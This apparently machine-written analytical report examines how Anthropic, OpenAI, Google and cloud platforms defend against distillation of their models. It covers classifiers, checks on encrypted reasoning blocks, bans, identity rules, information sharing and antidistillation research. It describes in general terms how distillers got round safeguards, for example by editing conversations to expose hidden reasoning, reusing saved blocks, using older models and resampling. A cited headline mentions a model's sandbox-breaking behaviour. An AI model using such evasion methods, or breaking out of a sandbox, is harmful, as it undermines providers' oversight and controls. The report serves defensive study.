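A classifier screens the content of requests, so it can catch an extraction attempt from an account that otherwise looks normal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, according to The Decoder. They sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and Anthropic said that over 95% of sessions were unaffected. That figure covers all three areas, so it gives little indication of how often the distillation classifier flagged requests.

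By October, Anthropic was using a two-stage classifier against extraction. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained to recognise direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Internal and external teams tried to bypass them, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found.

Anthropic had already used two stages in its Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. The first generation, in 2025, ran on all traffic. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. Anthropic explains that in the next generation, a probe that needs little computing power screens all traffic by reading Claude's activations, the numbers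 the model computes as it processes text. Only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, and the whole system adds about 1% to the computing power needed.

The distillation classifier may not use the same kind of probe, but any two-stage system offers a similar trade-off. The percentages below are assumptions.

| | Extraction requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the first stage passes on | 95% | 5% |
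| Share of those that the second stage blocks | 95% | 2% |
| Share blocked overall | 90% | 0.1% |

If 1% of all requests are extraction attempts, the second stage has to examine only about 6% of the traffic. A classifier that adds 23.7% to the cost when it runs on everything would then add about 1.4%. The system also blocks an ordinary request only if both stages misjudge it. But an extraction attempt gets through if either stage misses it. The first stage therefore has to send many harmless requests to the second, which can't catch an attempt it never receives.

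Classifiers of this kind offer little protection against someone who wants only Claude's answers. A user can ask Claude to fix a program, invent a practice task or grade a solution without asking for its hidden reasoning, and Zhipu allegedly wanted these outputs, among other things. To stop such requests, Anthropic has to recognise the network that sends them or the pattern they form together.

### How often a flag is right

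Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. How many of its flags are correct also depends on how common extraction is. If $r$ is the share of requests that are extraction attempts, $d$ the share of those that the classifier detects and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$P = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

Suppose the classifier screens 10 million requests, detects 90% of the extraction attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary requests.

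| | 1% of requests are extraction | 0.01% of requests are extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts flagged | 90,000 | 900 |
| Ordinary requests flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 90% | About 8% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both cases and wrongly flags about 10,000 requests in each. But where extraction is rare, more than nine in ten flags are mistakes, so an automatic ban after a single flag would mostly hit innocent customers.

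Linking accounts makes the flags more reliable. If Anthropic already suspects a network and half of its requests are extraction attempts, 99.9% of the classifier's flags there will be correct. Repeated flags on one account are also stronger evidence than a single flag. A programmer who sends 300 ordinary requests a day would be wrongly flagged about once every three days. An account at Alibaba's peak rate that sent only extraction attempts would be flagged more than 770 times a day.

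This assumes that errors are spread randomly across customers, which is unlikely. Someone whose legitimate work resembles extraction, such as a researcher studying how models explain their answers, could be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

Long tasks also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. A coding agent that sends 100 requests to complete one task has about a 10% chance ($1 - 0.999^{100}$) of being wrongly flagged at least once.

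Successful defences would also make the classifier's flags less reliable. If extraction attempts fell from 1% of requests to 0.1%, the share of flags that are correct would drop from 90% to 47%. Anthropic would then have to improve the classifier or rely more on other evidence to treat honest customers as fairly as before.

### Protecting the reasoning itself

Anthropic also tries to make the collected responses less useful, which can work even when it doesn't notice a campaign. Customers see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. But Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API returns it in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the customer can't read. The customer's software sends these back with the next request for Claude to use.

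According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers commonly edit the conversation before a thinking block to make Claude print the reasoning inside. Anthropic's API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed, in which case Claude answers without it.

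Anthropic introduced the check for new accounts, where it saw the highest concentration of abuse. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, it covers every API account, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

This check seems well suited to blocking the method that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek, which recovered reasoning from saved blocks in new sessions. A new session doesn't contain the conversation that produced the block, so the check should reject the block.

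On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic separately ties each thinking block to the account that created it, or to accounts in the same organisation. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error. This protects private information when someone shares or leaks a transcript, and makes it harder for banned distillers to resume saved sessions from a new account. Blocks from these models should also be worth much less than before to laboratories that buy transcripts, because they would need access to the seller's account to use them.

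Anthropic also stops older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Otherwise a distiller could collect reasoning traces from a newer model and use an older one to read them. Zhipu's employees had allegedly switched to an older Claude model because they thought its safeguards were weaker, so this is a realistic concern.

None of these restrictions hides Claude's final answers, the summaries of its reasoning or the commands it runs for the customer. The experiments on traces suggest that a student model can still learn a good deal from these outputs, though less than from full traces.

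*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a defence is likely to fail if the outputs still reveal enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. If that holds for Claude, how much its summaries reveal is as important as its encryption.

### Bans and charges

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. That number is small next to the 1.45 million accounts it banned for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025 alone, as reported in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A single reseller network had more than 20,000 accounts in February, so tens of thousands of bans may have closed only a few networks.

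The speed of the bans matters more. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins. At Alibaba's peak rate, a campaign could collect 250,000 exchanges in two hours, which is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. But Alibaba's campaign reached 151 million exchanges because it ran for months. If Anthropic had stopped it within two hours, Alibaba would have needed about 600 two-hour campaigns at its peak rate to collect as many, each with accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet banned.

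Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its safeguards block before Claude answers. KultureGeek reports that the rule applies only where Anthropic says the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. The aim is to make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find a way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the methods that had worked to run a larger campaign.

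Charging for blocked requests would hardly have discouraged that search. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. At that price, 12,000 blocked test requests would cost $960 if each contained 10,000 tokens. The charge would have much more effect on a campaign that kept sending blocked requests at full scale, because 3 million requests of that size each day would cost $240,000 a day.

These calculations assume that the distiller pays. If a reseller uses stolen cards or API keys, the victim pays, at least until someone notices the theft. Anthropic says resellers steal keys from legitimate companies, so the rule could add to those companies' losses.

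The direct cost should be small for most honest customers. At the maximum error rate, a programmer who sends 75,000 requests a year would have up to 75 wrongly blocked. If each blocked request contained 10,000 tokens, the charge would be about $6 a year. It would be higher for agents that send very long requests and for customers whose work often triggers the filter.

### Complaints from developers

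Honest developers may mind the interruptions more than the charges. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to comply with the new limits on conversations and reasoning traces.

Many programs have good reasons to edit an earlier conversation. A long-running coding agent may replace old messages with a short summary to keep the conversation within the model's limit, a practice called compaction. Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a task. Any of these edits can trigger an error under preserved thinking.

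Anthropic now provides its own versions of these functions through its API, which can summarise older messages and add or remove tools without altering the earlier conversation. Developers can also have the affected thinking blocks dropped. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because Claude may then write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. Users of Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications don't need to change anything.

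Anthropic points out that consistent conversations also let the API reuse recently processed text more often, which lowers costs and speeds up responses. But developers who adopt Anthropic's tools in place of their own will find it harder to switch to another provider.

The best-documented complaints are about related safeguards. When Fable 5 came out in June, researchers objected that Anthropic was downgrading some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic did not agree to stop the downgrades, but Fortune (2026) reported that it agreed to make them visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

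According to Anthropic's billing guide from the same month, which also covered distillation, the API would identify which classifier had blocked a request and could automatically retry it with Opus 4.8. This helps developers whose harmless requests trigger a filter, but distillers get the same information.

Complaints resumed in July, when Fable 5 returned with a new classifier after a 19-day suspension linked to US export controls. Anthropic had warned that the classifier might flag some legitimate coding tasks. Developer Rob Hallam complained about this, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. The benchmarking group BridgeMind said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because too many tasks were falling back to Opus 4.8.

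Nobody has independently verified BridgeMind's figures, and the article does not link them to the distillation classifier. A classifier with an error rate below 0.1% could hardly cause such a large drop, even in tasks that take 100 requests. Either another classifier was responsible, or BridgeMind's tests were unusually likely to trigger the distillation classifier.

Anthropic seems to have reduced the problem since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, but the article gives no separate figure for distillation.

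### How much the 90 to 99% figure proves

In a passage that Reuters quotes, Anthropic said the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". It also called its safeguards "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons".

A large drop in the amount of reasoning extracted is plausible, because the limits on thinking blocks directly obstruct methods that several laboratories had allegedly used at scale. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI also reports a large drop, from 54.0% to 0.2%, in the success rate of its own automated attacks on its models' hidden reasoning. But Anthropic's figure comes from its own measurements, which KultureGeek notes are not an independent audit.

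Anthropic can only count extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic detected all of them. If it now detects 5 units but misses another 15, it would report a 95% reduction when the true reduction is 80%. If Anthropic also missed a lot of extraction before the new measures, the reported reduction could be either too high or too low.

The amount of extraction can also fall for other reasons. Alibaba accounted for about 80% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu between May and July. If Alibaba had finished collecting the data it wanted, the total would have fallen by about 80% without any new defence. The US government's accusations and the Chinese regulator's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have discouraged some laboratories.

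Even an accurate figure would leave out much of what a laboratory can obtain, including Claude's final answers, which anyone with an account can still get, and transcripts that resellers have already sold. The figure also covers only Anthropic's platform. A laboratory that gives up on Claude may turn to another company's model, as Zhipu allegedly did for its cyber data, and Anthropic would record this as a success.

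The range from 90 to 99% is also wide. If Alibaba's campaign covered about 3 million tasks, as estimated above, a 90% reduction would leave reasoning from 300,000 of them, and a 99% reduction would leave 30,000. Raoof and colleagues got large gains from 100,000 traces or fewer, so a lab the size of Alibaba might still collect enough to help a student model, especially if it chose its tasks well. A campaign like Xiaomi's covered 8,000 tasks by the same estimate, and a 99% reduction would leave only 80, too few to be much use.

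The defences also cost Anthropic money. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Fable 5.2's standard prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $8 million if all were input and $40 million if all were output. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the traffic would have used cheaper models or come from accounts with stolen cards. Still, Anthropic turned down much revenue it could have kept, which makes it more credible that it takes the problem seriously.

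Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold against new techniques. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 10 November, it described the model's protections against distillation as its strongest so far. But Help Net Security's account of the launch repeats the October estimate and contains no new measurement.

Outsiders could test the claim without seeing any customer's data. With Anthropic's consent, an auditor could run simulated campaigns from accounts that Anthropic's investigators didn't know about, then check how many the investigators detected. If they detected 80 out of 100, the auditor would have a first estimate of how much extraction Anthropic's figures leave out. The auditor could also measure how much reasoning each campaign collected before Anthropic stopped it.

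## Access controls at OpenAI, Google and the cloud platforms

A lab that can no longer collect Claude's reasoning can try Gemini or GPT instead, so Anthropic's defences reduce distillation overall only if other providers' defences also work. Google and OpenAI have published less about theirs, but enough to show the main gaps.

### How Google handled the campaign against Gemini

Like Claude, Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts written to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks in languages other than English, which suggested to Google that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in those languages.

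Google says its systems recognised the campaign "in real time", protected the reasoning traces and lowered the risk. It doesn't say that it stopped the campaign, how many prompts it had answered before detecting it, whether any response contained full reasoning, or what happened to the accounts. If Google had closed the accounts early, the campaign would probably not have reached 100,000 prompts unless the operators kept opening new ones. Google may instead have kept answering but made the responses less useful.

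The same report mentions that Google has "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", but doesn't explain how they work. Operators know immediately that they have been detected if they lose an account, but they may keep paying for answers that are only slightly worse. Honest customers whom Google wrongly suspects also get worse answers and aren't told why.

Distillers may also notice such countermeasures. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese AI companies look for them by checking the quality of the responses they collect. This is plausible, because a developer that already grades every answer before training on it would see a sudden drop in scores.

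Google prohibits distillation from Gemini without permission and warns of takedowns and legal action, but its cloud business also sells distillation as a service. Requests from customers who have permission could look much like requests from those who don't, so Google can't treat every customer who seems to be distilling as a rule-breaker.

Google blamed private companies and researchers, and said it had seen no direct attacks on its leading models by government-backed hacking groups in 2025. The US agencies wrote in September 2026 that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the Chinese companies' campaigns. Both statements can be true, because a government can know about a company's activities without running them.

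### OpenAI's country list and identity checks

OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports API access, and China is not on it. Anyone who tries to sign up or create an API key from an unlisted country gets an error message, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* OpenAI also warns that it may block or suspend accounts for using its services outside the listed countries, or for offering them to others there. A reseller with a genuine account in Japan therefore breaks the rule when it forwards requests for a customer in Shanghai, even if all its own computers are in Japan.

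In April 2025, OpenAI announced a second control, called Verified Organisation, for access to its most advanced models. Singh reported in Business Standard that an organisation needs a government-issued ID from a supported country, that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that some organisations don't qualify.

The 90-day limit makes quick bans much more effective. Suppose a reseller wants to keep 100 verified organisations running at all times, and OpenAI bans each one after $L$ days. The reseller has to replace $100/L$ organisations a day, and it can't use any ID again for 90 days, so it needs

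$$N = \frac{100 \times 90}{L}$$

different IDs, as long as $L$ is no more than 90.

| Time until OpenAI bans an organisation | IDs the reseller needs |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 100 |
| 30 days | 300 |
| 10 days | 900 |
| 1 day | 9,000 |

This assumes that OpenAI lets someone reuse an ID after banning the organisation verified with it. If it doesn't, the reseller needs a new ID for every replacement, or 3,650 a year if OpenAI takes ten days to ban each organisation.

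Distillers can get around this check with borrowed identities or stolen API keys, as they can with Anthropic's. The rule also covers only some models, so a distiller could settle for one that doesn't require verification. The OpenThoughts results suggest that a weaker teacher is sometimes no worse for the student. The rule applies to organisations on OpenAI's developer platform, but the US agencies say Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

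OpenAI's third control is to hide its models' raw reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, says this is typical of companies with reasoning models, but it also describes methods that don't depend on the hidden text. A distiller can give the model someone else's reasoning and ask for improvements, or ask it to grade an answer and explain the grade. In both cases, the reply the customer asked for includes the useful reasoning. The Forum acknowledges that people also use every method it lists for harmless purposes, which makes detection difficult.

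In a February letter to Congress, OpenAI said DeepSeek had continued to extract results with increasingly sophisticated tactics, despite greater efforts to prevent misuse, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg article carried by Hindustan Times. If OpenAI is right, OpenAI's controls had failed to keep out a determined company. They may still have reduced the amount DeepSeek collected or made it more expensive to collect, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show this.

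### Why cloud platforms and routing services are a weak point

Customers can use a model without an account with its developer, because cloud platforms, routing services and many apps also provide access. The US agencies say Chinese AI companies use all of these routes. They also say that some routing services, which they call aggregators, automatically obscure information about the user.

Suppose a laboratory buys access from an aggregator, which in turn buys it from a cloud platform:

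1. The aggregator knows who paid, or at least what name the customer gave.
2. The cloud platform knows the aggregator, but may not be able to tell its customers apart.
3. The model's developer may see only that usage on the cloud platform has gone up.

The developer has the strongest reason to look for distillation but knows the least about the customer. The aggregator, which knows the most, earns money from every request and loses little if a customer trains a competitor to Claude.

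Many of the warning signs in the US agencies' advisory are also hard to use without dealing directly with the final customer. They include round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company (summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Round-the-clock use is suspicious on one programmer's account but normal on an aggregator's, because an aggregator has customers in different time zones. The company that deals directly with the final customer is therefore in the best position to notice suspicious use.

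Distillers can also divide a campaign across platforms so that no single company sees much of it. If an operator has 600 accounts, 100 on each of six platforms, an investigator who sees them all can check $600 \times 599/2 = 179{,}700$ pairs of accounts for shared payment cards or identical prompts. Six investigators who each see only their own platform can check a total of $6 \times 4{,}950 = 29{,}700$ pairs, about one in six, and will miss any card shared by accounts on different platforms.

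The problem is worse with business customers whose agreements require the provider to delete their prompts and responses immediately, for example because the customers handle medical or legal documents. Automated classifiers can still screen each request as it arrives, and billing records still show how much the customer used. But investigators can't search the deleted conversations for an extraction method they discover later, or compare the deleted responses with a competitor's model. Requiring every customer to accept storage would close this gap, but it would disadvantage those with good reasons for secrecy.

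Intermediaries can help detect distillation if they choose to. Microsoft's security researchers, not OpenAI's, reportedly noticed the large data transfers in 2024 that they thought might be linked to DeepSeek. An aggregator could also attach a fixed code to each customer's requests, which would let the developer group them by customer without learning any names. A distiller could still open several accounts with the aggregator, though.

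In May, the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) advised developers to analyse network data associated with aggregators. It also described a hacking group with links to China that used software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so such tools are used for espionage as well as distillation.

### Rules about location and rules about ownership

OpenAI's country list restricts where people can use the service. In 2025, Anthropic added a rule based on who owns the customer, which blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude even if they were based elsewhere. The table shows how each kind of rule would treat some typical customers on its own.

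| Customer | Location rule | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory in Beijing | Blocked | Blocked |
| The laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore | Allowed | Blocked |
| American company's engineer working in Beijing | Blocked | Allowed |
| Independent company in Singapore that sells transcripts to the laboratory | Allowed | Allowed |

The ownership rule's main advantage is that it closes the legal route in the second row. Without it, a Chinese laboratory could comply with the location rule by opening an office in Singapore and buying Claude in its own name, although it would still break Anthropic's terms if it trained a competing model on the responses.

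A provider can enforce a location rule automatically by checking where a connection seems to come from, though this isn't very reliable. An ownership rule takes more work to enforce. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up there. The Chinese company's financial stake in the start-up is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it can control the start-up through the holding company. A rule that blocks companies with more than 50% Chinese ownership would cover the start-up only if the provider traced control at each level instead of counting just the financial stake. The provider would also need reliable ownership records, which some countries don't publish.

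Neither rule is very effective against a customer who lies. Moonshot's relay allegedly used accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Anthropic says MiniMax hid its reseller behind a shell company. The ownership rule mainly stops companies that buy access openly, and it gives Anthropic clear grounds to close an account once it has identified the owner. It also affects companies that have never distilled anything. For example, a Chinese-owned game studio in Europe would lose access to Claude.

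### Sharing information between competitors

If investigators at different companies could compare their accounts, they would find some of the links that each of them misses. The Frontier Model Forum's members had a way to do this before the accusations of 2026. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as follows:

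- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including ways to get around them.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share details of who may be responsible and technical signs of their activity.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

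Distillation through false accounts fits most naturally under threats. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were using the Forum to detect this kind of distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

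The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's June testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). It helps that they include the three large cloud platforms that sell Claude, but they don't include xAI, whose Grok models the US agencies also named as a target, or any independent aggregator. The agencies want companies to share more intelligence across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers.

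American antitrust law limits what the members share because it restricts agreements between competitors, and the companies accused of distillation are competitors too. If OpenAI gives Anthropic a list of suspicious network addresses and Anthropic investigates them and decides for itself what to do, the legal risk is probably low. If the two companies agree that neither will sell to a particular start-up, a court might treat that as a boycott. Detailed account records could also reveal what a customer spends or which products it prefers, which competitors shouldn't normally tell each other.

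Bloomberg's sources said that companies were limiting the information they shared about distillation because they were unsure of these limits, and that the companies wanted clearer guidance from the government. Meserole asked for guidance on antitrust law and export controls. The companies' complaint is believable but deserves some caution, because they also benefit from looser antitrust rules for other reasons.

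In July, senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to remove the uncertainty. Schiff's office argues in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) that current law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but offers no equivalent protection for AI threats. According to Banks's office (2026), the bill would let AI companies share threat information and coordinate defences in good faith, but price-fixing and monopolisation would remain illegal. Schnabel and Crane support the idea in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) because they think the law should not deter legitimate cooperation on security.

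An article in ProMarket questions the need for a new law. It points out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in February into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and suggests that AI companies ask the regulators for advice. Such guidance might be enough for sharing simple technical indicators. A legal exemption would matter more if the companies wanted to act together, for example by closing a reseller's accounts on every platform at the same time so that it couldn't move its traffic elsewhere.

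There is little public evidence that the sharing has worked. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* states that members have exchanged information and that this has helped them improve their security, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention distillation. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude ran from May to July, after the companies had started sharing information about distillation. The sharing didn't prevent that campaign, although it may have helped Anthropic discover or measure it.

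Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If OpenAI wrongly flags a business and the other members act on the tip without checking it, the business could lose access to most of the leading American models at once. Members can reduce this risk by investigating a tip before they ban anyone.

### What the controls cost legitimate users

Developers who fail OpenAI's identity check have complained about it since it began. Five threads about verification problems, listed beneath a post by dalisoft (2025) on OpenAI's developer forum, had 170 replies and over 16,000 views by October 2025. The problem therefore affected more than a handful of people, but these figures don't measure the share of applicants who failed.

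Some verification failures seem unrelated to suspicious behaviour. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer blamed software for misreading the language of their documents. Support replied that OpenAI didn't allow another attempt and that staff couldn't reset the process. Another developer reported in *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)* that OpenAI had rejected a first application even though the details matched the ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists ordinary reasons for refusal, such as expired or damaged documents and information that doesn't match the account.

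Developers in this position lost access only to OpenAI's most advanced models and could still use its existing ones. That matters little for a simple chatbot, but it is a serious problem for anyone whose product depends on the best available model. The 90-day limit can also delay honest work. A consultant who used their own ID to set up organisations for three clients would have to wait 180 days after verifying the first to verify the third. OpenAI could reduce these problems by having a person review rejected applications, but reviewers would then also have to handle appeals from resellers.

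People in unserved countries can't get access by providing better documents. A university researcher in China who wants to study GPT's safeguards has no approved way to use the API from there, and many researchers have turned to resellers. Zhang and colleagues' audit found that resold models often seem not to be the ones advertised, so the country rules have probably introduced errors into published research, including safety research.

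The restrictions burden a doctoral student more than a large laboratory. The laboratory can pay for thousands of accounts and check whether resellers have substituted a different model, while the student may have one cheap reseller and no budget for an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic could give researchers in these countries supervised access through a university, with stored logs and limits on volume. A few hundred exchanges a day would be enough for many academic studies. At 300 a day, a distiller would need more than a year to collect as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

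## Experiments on outputs that resist or reveal distillation

Account bans and identity checks do not stop a laboratory from training on responses it already holds or buys from a reseller, so researchers have tried changing the responses themselves. Some try to make the text poor training material while keeping it useful to readers. Others hide a mark in the text so that the provider can later show that a student model learned from it.

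### Antidistillation sampling

At most points in a response, several next words would be suitable, but some are less useful than others for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes the teacher model produce these less useful words more often.

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. For each possible next token, the method estimates how much worse the proxy would get at a chosen task, such as mathematics, if it trained on that token. The teacher then picks token $v$ with probability

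$$P(v) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v\mid x) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $p_T(v \mid x)$ is the teacher's normal probability for $v$ after the text $x$, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated harm to the proxy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. If $\lambda$ is 0, the teacher generates text as usual.

To measure the harm directly, the provider would have to train the proxy on every token in the vocabulary and retest it each time, for every word of every response. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once the direction $g$ in which a small change to the proxy's weights $\theta$ makes it worse at the task most quickly. They then keep two copies of the proxy, one unchanged and one moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compare their probabilities:

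$$\hat\Delta(v\mid x) = \frac{\log p_P(v\mid x;\,\theta+\epsilon g) - \log p_P(v\mid x;\,\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Training on a token moves the weights partly in the harmful direction if moving them in that direction makes the token more likely. Each token of a response therefore requires only two extra runs of a small model.

In the example from the start, the teacher continued "The river was full of" with "fish" 60% of the time, "mud" 30% and "boats" 10%. Suppose $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for "fish", +0.5 for "mud" and 0 for "boats". At temperature 1, the probabilities become 38%, 52% and 10%. "Mud" is a sensible word, so the reader loses little. But if $\lambda\hat\Delta$ were +6 for "fiber", which the teacher would normally choose once in a thousand times, "fiber" would appear about 30% of the time.

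The published samples include such failures. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At a setting where it solved 82% of the problems, one response was readable apart from a strange phrase near the end. At a setting where it solved 71%, another response began by repeating "fiber" several times and refusing to help, then solved the problem correctly. At a setting where it solved 28%, much of the text was gibberish.

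Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also produces text that is hard to learn from. They used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters as the proxy and a Llama model of the same size as the student. To make the student less accurate than it was before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher solved only 20% of the problems. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still solved 70%. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families.

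Solving 70% of the problems is better than solving 20%, but customers would notice the lower accuracy and the odd text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that measuring the teacher's accuracy is not enough, because people also need to be able to read the reasoning.

### What a determined distiller can recover

The original experiment assumed that the distiller would send each question once and train on whatever came back. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, but gave the distiller more options. They looked only at settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

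| What the distiller did | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Trained on the responses as they came | Accuracy about 40% lower when the teacher's fell by 20% |
| Cleaned the responses first | Recovered much of the loss |
| Also sent at least twice as many requests | Recovered almost all of it at the three weakest settings |
| Also used an extra input option that some providers offer | Recovered almost all of it at every setting, given enough requests |

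The cleaning was simple, ran on the distiller's own machines and required no knowledge of the defence. If the defence makes more answers wrong, honest customers also have to ask again to get a right one. This makes the extra requests hard to forbid and lets a distiller make them without standing out.

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still weakens students that undergo reinforcement learning after distillation, as real developers' models do. They applied the sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, the students were weaker than one that had learned from normal responses. Reinforcement learning almost removed the difference at the two lower strengths, and those students also did better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which made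 the teacher nearly useless.

Reinforcement learning can repair so much because it needs only occasional successes to reward. Suppose a student trained on normal traces solves a certain problem 30% of the time, and one trained on spoiled traces solves it 10% of the time. In 16 attempts, the first has a 99.7% chance of at least one success and the second has an 81% chance, so both can improve with further training.

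The student in this experiment had only 0.5 billion parameters and the tasks were all mathematical, so the result may not hold for a large coding model. Savani and colleagues also did not include data cleaning or reinforcement learning in their measurements. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses all have the skills to do both, so the measurements are a poor guide to how well the method would work against them.

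### Rewriting or withholding the reasoning

A provider can also let the teacher answer normally and then change the response. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of doing this. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general conversation, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the altered answers.

Paraphrasing the answers gave essentially no protection. Even with the heaviest paraphrasing, the student model scored 69.4% on the mathematics test, compared with 67.8% for one trained on the original answers. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected its mathematics or coding. Honest customers would also receive these wrong answers.

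Removing the reasoning was the only measure that made a large difference. It cut the mathematics score to 31.4% but did not lower the coding score, probably because a program contains most of the steps that a student model needs to learn. This seriously limits the measure's value to providers, since several of the accused laboratories allegedly wanted coding ability most.

Jiang used a student model that was already capable before the experiment. Some of the defences may look weak because the student had little left to learn.

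Rewriting can work much better when it is designed to harm the student. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each reasoning trace to be less useful for training while keeping the right answer and the general meaning. An automated search tried many versions of the rewriting instructions and kept those that most harmed a set of proxy students.

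The best version reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces, and left it below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. More capable students lost more accuracy. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes.

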